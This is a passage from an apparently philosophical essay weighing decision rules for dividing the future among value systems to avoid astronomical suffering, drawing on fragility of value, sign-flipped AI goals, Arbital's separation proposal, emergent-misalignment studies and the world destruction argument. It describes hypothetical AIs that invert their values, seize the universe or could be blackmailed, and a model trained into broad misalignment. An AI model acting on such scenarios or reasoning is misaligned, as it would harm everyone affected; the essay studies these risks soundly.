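If any astronomical suffering counts as the worst outcome, C should control everything, because adding A raises the chance from 0.00001 to about 0.2. If the worst outcome is losing at least two thirds of the resources, the safest choice is to divide them between B and C. If the worst outcome is losing everything, the safest choice is to include all three, because the chance that they all fail is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.00001, or 2 in a billion. A judge who cares only about avoiding that last outcome therefore has a reason to give A a third of the universe, even though she thinks there is a one in five chance that A will torture people.

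Systems that share technology, or fight each other, would not fail independently. Even then, the chance that all three fail can't be higher than the chance that C fails, since C is one of the three. In the bottom row, correlation could remove the advantage of sharing, but it couldn't make sharing worse than C alone unless sharing made C more dangerous, as it might if the parties threatened one another.

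The top row fits the usual concern about astronomical suffering better than the bottom row, because a third of the accessible universe is already an astronomical amount. The expected loss gives the same result. With three equal shares, 6.7 percent of all resources would go to causing suffering on average, compared with 0.001 percent under C alone. To get the opposite result, the judge would have to think losing the last third is far worse than losing the first.

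### Putting suffering before everything else

A judge might instead give the prevention of astronomical suffering lexical priority over everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to model such priorities with pairs of numbers. The first number is −1 if an act does the forbidden thing and 0 if it doesn't, and the second covers everything else. The chooser compares the expected values of the first number and considers the second only if those are exactly equal.

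In the example, a system with probability p has an expected first number of −p, and an unused share has 0. The unused share therefore ranks higher whenever p is above zero, so the exclusion threshold is zero. The formula for suffering-weighted expected value gives the same threshold as w grows without bound, because 1/(1 + wk) approaches zero. All three systems are excluded, regardless of how much good they would probably do or how large their shares are.

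Lexical priority differs from maximin when no option is safe. Maximin then produces a tie, but lexical priority still depends on the probabilities, so the judge should give everything to C. If a fourth system had a chance of 1 in 100,001, compared with C's 1 in 100,000, she should give everything to that system, even if its good outcome were only a millionth as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical" because it requires people to minimise the probability of a violation no matter what else they must give up.

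Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, discusses the objection that all lexical priorities lead to unacceptable choices under uncertainty. Huemer (2010) raises this objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. He asks what someone who accepts such a priority should do when an act might or might not violate it, and considers three answers.

On the zero risk tolerance view, an act is ruled out if there is any chance that it violates an absolute principle. Huemer objects that almost everything has some probability of violating almost any principle. For example, whatever you do now might break a promise that you made years ago and have forgotten. If breaking promises is absolutely wrong, then this view makes every action wrong. Similarly, an absolute ban on punishing the innocent would prevent courts from convicting anyone whose guilt was less than certain. Applied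 to value systems, the same reasoning would exclude nearly every one, because nearly every one has some chance of leading to worst-case suffering.

On the maximal risk tolerance view, the priority applies only if the violation is certain. That would save B and C, but also A, because a large enough benefit could justify a 20 percent or even a 99 percent chance of astronomical suffering. In practice, nothing is completely certain, so the priority would never exclude anyone. Huemer's remaining answer is to set a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1, which he thinks leads to its own paradoxes.

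Some people would arrive at a zero threshold without a lexical ranking. Every formula with both +s and −ks rests on the assumption that enough good can make up for suffering. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that it isn't obvious in what sense a good could "outweigh" suffering, or what would justify the claim that it does. If nothing can, the judge should delete the +s, which leaves −pwks. This is negative for any p above zero, however small the weight. A person can therefore reach complete exclusion from a fairly modest-sounding doubt about whether one being's happiness compensates for another's pain.

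### Ordinary caution

Most people who dislike risk are far less extreme than this, and a well-developed theory describes how they choose. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their values and beliefs. Her rule is to maximise risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. It starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and then adds each possible improvement on it. For outcomes ranked from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the formula is

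REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here u is the utility of an outcome, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(P) = P², so that an improvement with an 80 percent chance of happening gets a weight of only 64 percent.

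Buchak describes someone choosing between a dull, stable job and a risky start-up. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up is certain to provide at least 1, and has an 80 percent chance of at least 4, a 30 percent chance of at least 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would slightly prefer it. With r(P) = P², its value drops to 3.10, and the cautious person takes the stable job.

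A share of the future has only two outcomes in the example, so its risk-weighted value is

−ks + r(1 − p)(1 + k)s.

This is negative when r(1 − p) is less than k/(1 + k), and the size of the share cancels once more. If r(x) = xⁿ and k is large, the exclusion threshold is approximately

1/(n(1 + k)).

Squaring the probabilities, as the cautious job-seeker does, therefore halves the threshold. If k is 100, the threshold falls from about 0.01 to about 0.005. The judge still excludes A and admits B and C.

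We can illustrate how much caution it would take to exclude them with an example from Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, about a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. With n = 1.5, which Pettigrew regards as moderate risk aversion, she would accept a guarantee of 35 new species in place of an even chance of seeing 100 or none. A judge with k = 100 would need an n of about 10 to exclude B. With that n, the birdwatcher would prefer one new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. Excluding C would take an n of about 995, and she would then prefer one species for certain to a 99 percent chance of 100.

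Hardly anyone is that cautious. Normal risk aversion can lower the threshold by a factor of about two, which matters for borderline cases. Moral views about suffering can lower it by a factor of thousands, and a judge who starts with k = 10,000 would exclude B even without being risk averse.

### Caution on behalf of others

The judge's own attitude to risk may not be the right one to use, because her decision would almost entirely affect other people. Pettigrew, who applies Buchak's theory to human extinction, discusses Buchak's proposal that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. He thinks this goes too far, since even a one-in-a-million chance that the person was very cautious would then determine the decision. But he agrees that more cautious people should count for more. In his example,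 eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and the leader has no time to consult the others. Five would want to go on and three would not, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, share the sense that many people would want the leader to turn back, but they explain it differently, on the grounds that she would be exposing people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They point out that it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even though the recipient might be risk averse, because nobody can get hurt. Their explanation covers both cases, whereas Pettigrew has to limit his principle to choices that could harm someone.

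They also argue that future people's attitudes can't settle the matter, because our choices affect what those attitudes will be. Suppose you could have a child in your turbulent twenties, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious, or wait until your thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk will favour the choice you didn't make, because caution favours waiting and love of risk favours going ahead.

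The judge would face this problem on a huge scale, since value systems shape the people who grow up under them. If she excluded B because its future citizens might be timid, she might be deferring to people who would exist only if she admitted B. Even if she did defer to them, Buchak's principle covers only reasonable attitudes. n = 995 hardly seems reasonable, so the principle probably couldn't justify excluding C when k is 100.

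### Unlimited caution

As n increases without limit, r(x) = xⁿ falls to zero for every probability below 1, and the rule becomes maximin. Easwaran instead proposes letting the weights become infinite at the worst outcome while keeping them above zero everywhere else. The judge still chooses the option with the better worst case, but if the worst cases tie, she can break the tie, as she couldn't under maximin, by weighing the value and probability of all the remaining outcomes.

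Two of his functions for this are −log(1 − x) and tan(πx/2), which both go to infinity as x approaches 1. Either would exclude A, B and C if the judge could safely leave the resources unused. If she must use everything, all the worst cases tie, and she can compare the same three divisions as before. The scores below use natural logarithms and a scale on which losing everything is worth 0 and complete success 1.

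| Division | Score with −log(1 − x) | Score with tan(πx/2) |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 11.5 | about 64,000 |
| B and C, half each | 12.7 | about 32 million |
| A, B and C, a third each | 10.0 | about 106 million |

The best division under the logarithm gives B and C half each and excludes the regime, while the best division under the tangent includes it. The tangent rises much more steeply near 1, so it assigns enormous value to reducing the chance of total loss from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 500 million. Both functions give the worst case absolute priority, and both obey the principle that improving any outcome makes an option better. Yet they give different answers about whether a regime that might well use a third of the universe for torture should get it. Absolute priority for the worst case is therefore not enough to decide whether to include the regime.

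### Applying the rule again

After excluding some systems, the judge can apply the same rule again to those that remain. The result depends on whether the rule has a fixed threshold.

Suppose she uses suffering-weighted expected value with wk = 10,000. The threshold is about 1 in 10,000, so she excludes A and B and gives their shares to C. On the second round C controls everything, but the size of a share doesn't affect the threshold, and C's 1 in 100,000 chance is still low enough. The process stops there unless the probabilities change. Removing A and B could lower C's probability, because no rivals would threaten it, or raise it, because nobody could step in if C went wrong. If it rose above the threshold, she would have to exclude C too.

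Now suppose she has no threshold and at each step bars the riskiest remaining system. Barring A first reduces the chance of any astronomical suffering from about 1 in 5 to about 1 in 1,000, and barring B then reduces it to 1 in 100,000. The second step is as well justified as the first, since each makes such suffering at least a hundred times less likely. If she is allowed to leave resources unused, she can then bar C and reduce the chance to zero. Otherwise she has to stop at C, because there is no other system left to compare it with.

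This rule stops excluding systems only when one or none is left, however safe they all were. If she started with a thousand systems, all safer than C, she would still bar at least 999 of them. Following the rule also makes her less safe in one sense, because the chance of losing everything rises from 2 in a billion with three equal shares to 10 in a billion with two, and to 10,000 in a billion with C alone.

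It isn't clear what would count as the last system, either. C's supporters won't agree about everything, and some might be slightly more likely than others to cause a disaster, perhaps because they trust machines more or are quicker to make threats. The judge could treat each faction as a separate value system and bar the riskier ones. She could then do the same to the individuals in the last faction, until one person controlled everything.

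## Whether one's own values survive, and which others do

Even excluding everyone but one person wouldn't be safe, because someone the judge trusts today may want something quite different in twenty years.

### From other people to oneself

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) follows a similar chain of mistrust, starting from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky thinks our values have many parts, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. People who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. People who didn't care about contact with reality might live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A civilisation that didn't care about consciousness might be full of busy, successful robots that feel nothing.

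The argument for fragility goes roughly like this. Two sets of values might agree about almost every choice people face today. A vastly powerful agent with the first set would search through far more possible worlds than anyone has considered and build the one it rated highest. That world would be so unlike ours that we could infer little about its worth under the second set from the two sets' agreement on everyday choices. We should expect it to be no better by the second set than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would find worthless.

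Carlsmith then points out that this reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. He has friends who would be content with the illusion machines, or with endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are no better than paperclip makers. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often think like classical utilitarians and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power they would empty the universe, while classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss. Classical utilitarians might also split over the exact definition of pleasure, and each faction would see the other's paradise as a waste of galaxies. Selfishness makes the disagreement worse, since each person's ideal future is good for that person in particular.

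The argument also applies to a person's own future values. She might read a book, fall in love or have a minor illness, and never have exactly the same values again. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, she can't trust the person she will be next year. She could trust only her present self, whose values will have changed by the time she works this out.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks the values of a great many humans would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that each premise is open to dispute. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, though he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who replies that faces could be called "fragile" too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet machine learning systems that imitate faces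 almost never leave out the nose, so learning systems may not make the errors in values that would ruin the future.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more limited result. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and researchers test an AI by checking how often its ratings of them differ from human ratings. If humans don't consider any state perfect, a test that tolerates even one disagreement can pass an AI that brings about the worst state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. Humans rate the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes two trains crash at 0. The AI agrees with them about the other three settings but rates the crash at 1, so it crashes the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an AI could agree with humans about 1,023 of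 them and still choose the crash.

The proof shows that such an AI could exist, not that one is likely. If the AI chose one of the 1,024 settings at random to give a perfect score, and only one setting caused a crash, the chance of a crash would be 1 in 1,024. Real errors aren't random like this, and Cross and colleagues say estimating the probability would require assumptions about which values training tends to produce.

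### A wasted galaxy and a galaxy of torment

Carlsmith's argument is about lost value more than suffering. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the result of events unrelated to human preferences from the result of a capable agent that sets out to defeat those preferences. In their analogy, clearing a rainforest is a catastrophe for the animals that live there, but it would arguably be much worse if people set out to torture them.

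To someone who worries only about lost value, a galaxy turned into paperclips is worth about as much as an unused one. She has a reason to want the galaxy for herself, but if nobody else is going to use it, she has no reason to keep it from the paperclip makers. Only someone who thinks some uses of a galaxy are worse than none would prefer to leave it unused.

Two people can also disagree about nearly everything that makes life good and still agree that agony is bad. Yudkowsky disagrees with Carlsmith's friends about illusion machines, but neither side has any reason to expect the other to build torture chambers. So even if the fragility argument is right, and most people would find each other's ideal futures worthless, we wouldn't know how likely any of those futures is to contain astronomical suffering.

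In the comments on *An even deeper atheism*, Matthew Barnett objects that if other people's values are as alien to ours as the argument implies, then every newborn is one more competitor, and ordinary population growth is bad for each of us by our own selfish standards. He would have more relative power in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but he doubts that he would be better off. He also doubts that 8 billion humans are better off alone than among 80 billion human-level agents, nine tenths of them AIs, unless the AIs are warlike or band together against people. If an argument for the danger of AI applies equally to population growth, he thinks the argument is flawed.

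This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people with different values are a threat at any scale. It is less effective against Carlsmith's version, in which someone takes over the universe and then reshapes all of it, because newborns rarely grow up to do that. Carlsmith says that people get along partly because they never have to find out what the others would do with absolute power, and he suggests treating the problem as one of the balance of power as well as values.

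Holders of a share of the future would have more power than an ordinary person but not absolute power, so how far Barnett's reply applies depends on how much they could do without anyone stopping them. But a judge who follows maximin can't use his reply at all. Any child might grow up to be a dictator, so if such a judge thinks that not having the child is perfectly safe, she should oppose every birth.

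### Near misses

A near miss is an attempt to realise good values that goes slightly wrong and produces a far worse outcome than not trying. The AI at the railway junction is a small example, because it understood the humans' wishes almost perfectly. Tomasik describes two cases on a cosmic scale in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering.

In the first, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, and its makers tell it to maximise them. A cosmic ray then strikes its memory and reverses the sign of this goal, so the AI minimises them instead and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for sign errors.

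But people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied that a hacker's email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Typing gibberish would have done no harm. DiGiovanni mentions a case in which the AI company OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. A bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

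Tomasik considers his second case, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic than SignFlip. Humans ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds vast numbers of brains with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. There would be far less suffering per galaxy than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause any, but he still finds the prospect terrifying.

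DiGiovanni explains why an AI with almost the right values could be more dangerous than one with completely wrong values. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal is unlikely to try to increase it. But if an AI has learned to give weight to suffering, a fairly simple error could make it try to increase suffering rather than reduce it.

Campaigning for compassion could therefore make the worst outcomes worse. If activists persuade humanity that insects matter and SignFlip then happens, the AI will torment ants and cockroaches as well as people. Tomasik makes a similar point about cows in MisconfiguredMinds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person should therefore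 expect a universe of damaged cow minds to be worse than one of damaged human minds.

Near misses also happen without powerful machines. In one of Tomasik's examples, Anthony persuades Briana to care about animals because he wants people to protect them and their habitats. Briana notices how much wild animals suffer and starts campaigning to reduce their habitats. Anthony would have preferred her to take up an unrelated interest, such as stamp collecting.

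### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a calculation to argue that values opposed to suffering might do more harm than good. He supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering it could. People who oppose suffering can at best remove that millionth, but an AI that inverted their values would produce all the suffering possible.

Let d be the fraction of possible suffering that the future would contain by default, and q the chance of inversion. Without the anti-suffering values, the expected suffering is d. With them, it is at least q, even if they remove all suffering whenever they aren't inverted. So their existence makes things worse in expectation if

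q > d.

If d is one in a million, any chance of inversion above one in a million is too high. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation that gives no extra weight to suffering or to the worst case. The compassionate system C in the earlier example had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing astronomical suffering. If all of that risk came from inversion, C's chance of inversion would be ten times the limit.

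The limit is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the values would remove only a fraction e of the default suffering, and a failure would produce only a fraction m of the worst possible suffering, the limit is approximately ed/m.

| Default suffering, as a fraction of what is possible | How much of it the values would remove | Severity of a failure, compared with the worst possible | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
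|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | All | The same | 1 in 1 million |
| One millionth | A tenth | The same | 1 in 10 million |
| One millionth | All | A thousandth | 1 in 1,000 |
| One thousandth | All | The same | 1 in 1,000 |

The first row is Tomasik's own example, and the others vary one assumption at a time. The last row implies, oddly, that the more suffering a person expects in the future anyway, the safer it is for them to oppose suffering, because they have more to gain and less to lose.

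People who want more of something rare don't have this problem. Most futures will contain very few paperclips, so an AI that inverted a paperclip maximiser's values could only destroy those few, while an AI that shared them could make an astronomical number. Someone who wants less of something already rare has little to gain and an astronomical amount to lose.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it does a lot of good among people who can research such questions, and that wider public concern would produce more of them. He is less sure that anyone should try to write concern for suffering explicitly into an AI.

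He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than AIs with completely alien goals. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand humans well enough to avoid causing the most extreme agony, such as torture or being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would not hold back from simulating creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. But outcomes close to SignFlip could be so terrible that they might make near misses worse overall, even if very unlikely.

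### Keeping a system away from the worst outcomes

If a small error can turn good values into the worst possible ones, designers could try to build AI so that no small error has this effect. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes this as a design principle. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A single sign error could lead an AI with a complete description of human values to produce such an outcome. If the AI is vulnerable to blackmail, a blackmailer could also use the description to find the most effective threat against it.

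Arbital first considers adding a decoy. The designers could tell the AI that a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it is worse than anything else in the universe, including torture. If the AI's goals were inverted, it would cover the universe in these papers, which would be no worse than covering it in paperclips, and a blackmailer would threaten to print some rather than to torture anyone. But a clever AI would realise that nobody would print them if it didn't object to them, so it would remove the objection when it designed its successor. The designers could instead choose something that is bound to happen occasionally anyway, and make the AI dislike it only enough to make a little effort to prevent it.

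Arbital's preferred solution is to build an early AI without a complete account of human values, and in particular without any account of what people consider worse than death. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators hadn't approved. Human trainers could give death and torture the same label, "bad". If someone then reversed the AI's goals, it would have no description of torture to aim at.

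Designers may be able to keep an AI well away from every design that would deliberately fill the universe with torment, because there are very few such designs. They can't keep the same distance from designs that could destroy the world, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close to one that could destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other.

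Two commenters object. One points out that an AI that can't distinguish death from torture would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other can't see how an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. For example, to learn that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

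Experience with language models gives the second reader some support. If researchers train a well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful examples, it may start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In one case, 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators. Owain Evans, in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, describes a sort of "knob" that researchers can turn to make a model more or less evil.

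*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the one model tested, a structure linked to broad misalignment existed before any harmful training. Adding this structure to the untouched model's internal activity produced broad misalignment, and keeping it out during the harmful training prevented the misalignment. This suggests that a well-behaved model can already contain much of what produces bad behaviour.

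Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They find no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one affected model to another, and they argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In their experiments, a model behaved worse the more closely a question resembled its harmful training data. The average correlation between a question's distance from that data and evil behaviour was −0.73.

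Changing the text used earlier in a model's training may not be enough either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose early training contained different mixtures of text about AI behaviour. Some misbehaved much less at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful training. The text was about AI rather than suffering, so this doesn't directly test Arbital's proposal. The experiments also involve chatbots giving bad answers, which is very different from SignFlip. But the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce s-risks too.

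### Which views would pass

The judge can now ask what each candidate would do with a galaxy, how it could go wrong, and which rules would admit it.

Worst-case arguments can exclude even a view that aims only to minimise suffering. Its holders would probably create few new minds and would try to stop others from creating miserable ones. But inverting this view would be more dangerous than inverting any other, and threats to cause suffering would work better on its holders than on those of almost any other view. Judged by expected suffering, it passes if the chance of inversion is low enough compared with the suffering it would prevent. Like anything else that might cause a disaster, it fails both maximin and lexical priority if the judge has a perfectly safe alternative. Otherwise, lexical priority would choose it only if it had the lowest chance of disaster, which good intentions don't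 guarantee.

"Positive utilitarianism", the view that happiness counts and suffering doesn't, does surprisingly well in SignFlip because an AI that inverted it would try to minimise happiness. The universe would then be joyless rather than tortured. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for the view. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, its holders would fill galaxies with minds that might be miserable. Even if nothing went wrong, they would accept any amount of agony as a side effect of slightly more happiness. A judge who cares about suffering could admit them to the future only if she thought inversion was the main danger, or if she gave suffering so little weight that their mistakes hardly mattered.

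Value systems that consider nothing worse than a universe without happiness could easily pass a worst-case test if they applied it themselves. By their standard, an unused galaxy is already as bad as possible, so giving them a share of the galaxies can't turn out worse than leaving those galaxies unused. Maximin therefore gives them no reason to exclude themselves.

The paperclip maximiser represents values that are indifferent to minds. Tomasik puts its near-miss risk at roughly zero, because nobody has tried to give it human values. Nobody could blackmail it by threatening to torture people. The danger is in by-products, such as simulated creatures that suffer. DiGiovanni suggests it might also create them to predict the behaviour of aliens and avoid harmful encounters. *Risks of astronomical suffering* includes a similar case, in which an AI kills all humans and then simulates many suffering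 alien civilisations. A judge who weighs probabilities could admit a paperclip maximiser if she thought such by-products were unlikely enough.

Modest views are satisfied with a few planets or a single galaxy. Their holders have little reason to seek more, which limits how much suffering they could cause, though not the probability that they cause some. Suffering-weighted expected value can therefore favour giving them a small share even if it would exclude them from a large one. But an AI that inverted a modest person's values might still seek suffering on a vast scale unless her dislikes were as local as her wishes. If she would be content with one village but is appalled by cruelty anywhere in the universe, the AI would want cruelty everywhere.

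Some views forbid creating anyone who might suffer, which rules out almost everyone. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, discusses the philosopher Christopher Belshaw's defence of the common intuition that we have a reason not to create people whose lives would be bad, but no reason to create people just because their lives would be good. Belshaw argues that the reasons behind this intuition also make it wrong to create people whose lives would be worth living.

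If people who accepted this view controlled a galaxy, they would leave it uninhabited. They would never cause MisconfiguredMinds or spread wildlife to other planets. But an AI that inverted their values would create as many beings capable of suffering as possible. People who held the view would also need something to guard the galaxy, and sophisticated guards might be able to suffer. Whether the view passes maximin depends on whether the galaxy would stay uninhabited.

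The table compares the candidates on four kinds of failure. Tomasik's comparison covers only the first two columns, and the other two extend it to by-products and threats.

| View | Its aims are inverted | Its idea of a happy mind is wrong | Suffering as a by-product | Threats to cause suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise suffering | As much suffering as possible | Little harm, as it creates few minds | Tries to prevent it | Very effective |
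| Only happiness counts | No happiness | Galaxies of damaged minds | Ignores it | No effect |
| Indifferent to minds | Few paperclips | No effect | Ignores it | No effect |
| Satisfied with little | Depends on what it opposes elsewhere | A few damaged minds | Limited by its size | Some effect |
| Create no one | As many potential sufferers as possible | No effect | Tries to prevent it | Very effective |

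No view does best in every column, so the judge has to decide which failures are likely. Suppose a full inversion would produce the maximum possible suffering, and MisconfiguredMinds would produce a thousandth of that. If the chance of inversion is 1 in a million and the chance of a wrong idea of happiness is 1 in 100, the suffering-minimising view causes a millionth of the maximum in expectation, and the happiness-only view causes ten millionths. But if the chance of inversion is 1 in 10,000, the suffering-minimising view is ten times as dangerous as the other. Evidence about the reliability of computer memory could therefore change which view a judge trusts, if she is relying only on these estimates.

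Being safe from inversion or blackmail is a strange reason to prefer one moral philosophy to another, and it has nothing to do with whether the philosophy is true. A view often passes these tests because of something it leaves out. Positive utilitarianism is safe from inversion because its supporters don't care about agony, and paperclip makers are immune to blackmail because they don't care about anyone. Making a value system safer by removing whatever could be inverted or threatened would also remove most of the reasons people had for admiring it.

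### Exempting one's own view

The judge may still want to avoid excluding her own value system. She can do so honestly if she has evidence that it is safer than the others and would accept the same evidence for any of them.

Many arguments for an exemption fail the second condition. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the researcher Wei Dai argues that humanity should hold on to the universe's resources for now instead of sharing them with AIs that have different values. Our descendants can still share later if they conclude that sharing is right, but they may not be able to take back resources already given away. Carlsmith replies that the programmers in his thought experiment could use the same argument to withhold power from the rest of humanity, promising to share it later if they decided they should. Anyone can make this argument for themselves, so it doesn't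 help the judge decide whom to exempt.

Dai answers that the programmers' case is different, for reasons that should worry a judge who trusts herself. Other people wouldn't believe the programmers would share power later, which would lead to conflict. The programmers also shouldn't trust their own reflection. Dai thinks individuals and small groups have a poor record of solving moral problems alone, because they easily become overconfident or get stuck. Arguably, only humanity as a whole has shown it can keep making progress in philosophy.

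Sincerity isn't enough to justify exempting one's own values. The people in Tomasik's examples all meant well, and a near miss can happen only to someone who was trying to do good. Evidence that other people can check would be better. Engineers could test how often a system's goals become inverted, and whether it contains any description of the worst outcomes. Historians could look at what people with these values did when they had power, and whether anyone could stop them when they went wrong. Estimates from critics would be especially useful, since critics have no reason to flatter the person claiming the exemption.

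The judge should also allow for the possibility that she has flattered herself. Suppose she puts the chance that her own values lead to disaster at one in a million and everyone else's at one in a thousand. If there is a 1 percent chance that she is fooling herself and her values are really as risky as the rest, the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001,

or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times her first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong about herself. With wk at 100,000, her exclusion threshold is about 1 in 100,000. She would have passed easily on her first estimate, but now she has to exclude herself.

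This doubt would remain even if most of society shared the judge's values. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that aligning powerful AI with our present values could preserve and amplify our moral blind spots, and perhaps make them permanent. A judge can allow for the possibility that she has blind spots without being able to identify them.

She might instead say that she wants to keep her values simply because they are hers. That is at least candid, and most people probably feel the same way. But it isn't a claim that her values are safer, and the people she has excluded could say the same about theirs.

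How much evidence a proponent of the argument needs to exempt her own values depends on her decision rule. If she accepts any risk below a threshold above zero, she and others can each try to show that their values' risk is below it. If she follows maximin and has a perfectly safe alternative, no amount of evidence will help, because maximin does not depend on probabilities. Keeping a share of the future for her own values anyway would be special pleading, even if they are the safest of all.

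## Whether an empty future is any safer

Maximin and lexical priority exclude nearly everyone only when the judge has a perfectly safe alternative. So far that alternative has been to leave a share unused, with a value of 0. If she leaves every share unused, the future is empty and no sentient being exists to suffer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how she values a populated future that might go badly wrong, and on whether the resources would stay unused.

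Philosophers have mostly discussed a harsher case, ending a world that already has people in it. They use it to test moral theories, not to propose doing it.

### The world destruction argument

Karl Popper suggested that morality should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" rather than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), treated this as a complete moral theory and offered a counterexample. Suppose a ruler could end the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so killing them all now would reduce suffering. Under negative utilitarianism, he would therefore have a duty to do so, although nearly everyone would call it wicked.

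Popper had also proposed that we tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and the ruler arguably violates both principles. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and in this case there would be no long run. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, in another paper called *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian.

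The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955 for his own view, that no good can make up for certain evils. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) repeats the objection and adds that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means.

Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, has a similar problem. This view implies that someone would be right to kill everybody and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater, even if the world were already a paradise. Negative utilitarianism would forbid this if the replacements would suffer more in total. Knutsson also finds killing to prevent something terrible less objectionable than killing to make room for extra happiness. He concludes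 that people who reject negative utilitarianism in favour of the traditional kind need a different argument.

This is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks that killing everyone would be wrong on either ground, because she can reject both theories. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer implies a duty to end all sentient life. He replaces its hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs.

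A judge who leaves a distant galaxy unused kills nobody, so the objection doesn't apply to her directly. In a later paper, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) defends a distinction she could use. He thinks it is no disaster for a planet to be lifeless or to stay that way, but that we should treat involuntary extinction much like any other event that kills a great many people.

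He also argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to extreme harm, without their consent, for a benefit that goes to others and relieves nothing bad. Filling a galaxy would often do this, because the people who would suffer if things went badly would mostly not be the ones who would flourish if things went well, so they would never have had a chance of the benefit.

The judge can therefore refuse to populate a galaxy and also refuse to harm anyone who already exists. But maximin compares only outcomes, so it gives her no reason to treat a death differently from a birth that never happens. She would have to get that distinction from another part of her ethics.

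### The case for pessimism

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think the collision would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good overall, and agnostics think we can't tell. Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, but he doesn't claim it is true.

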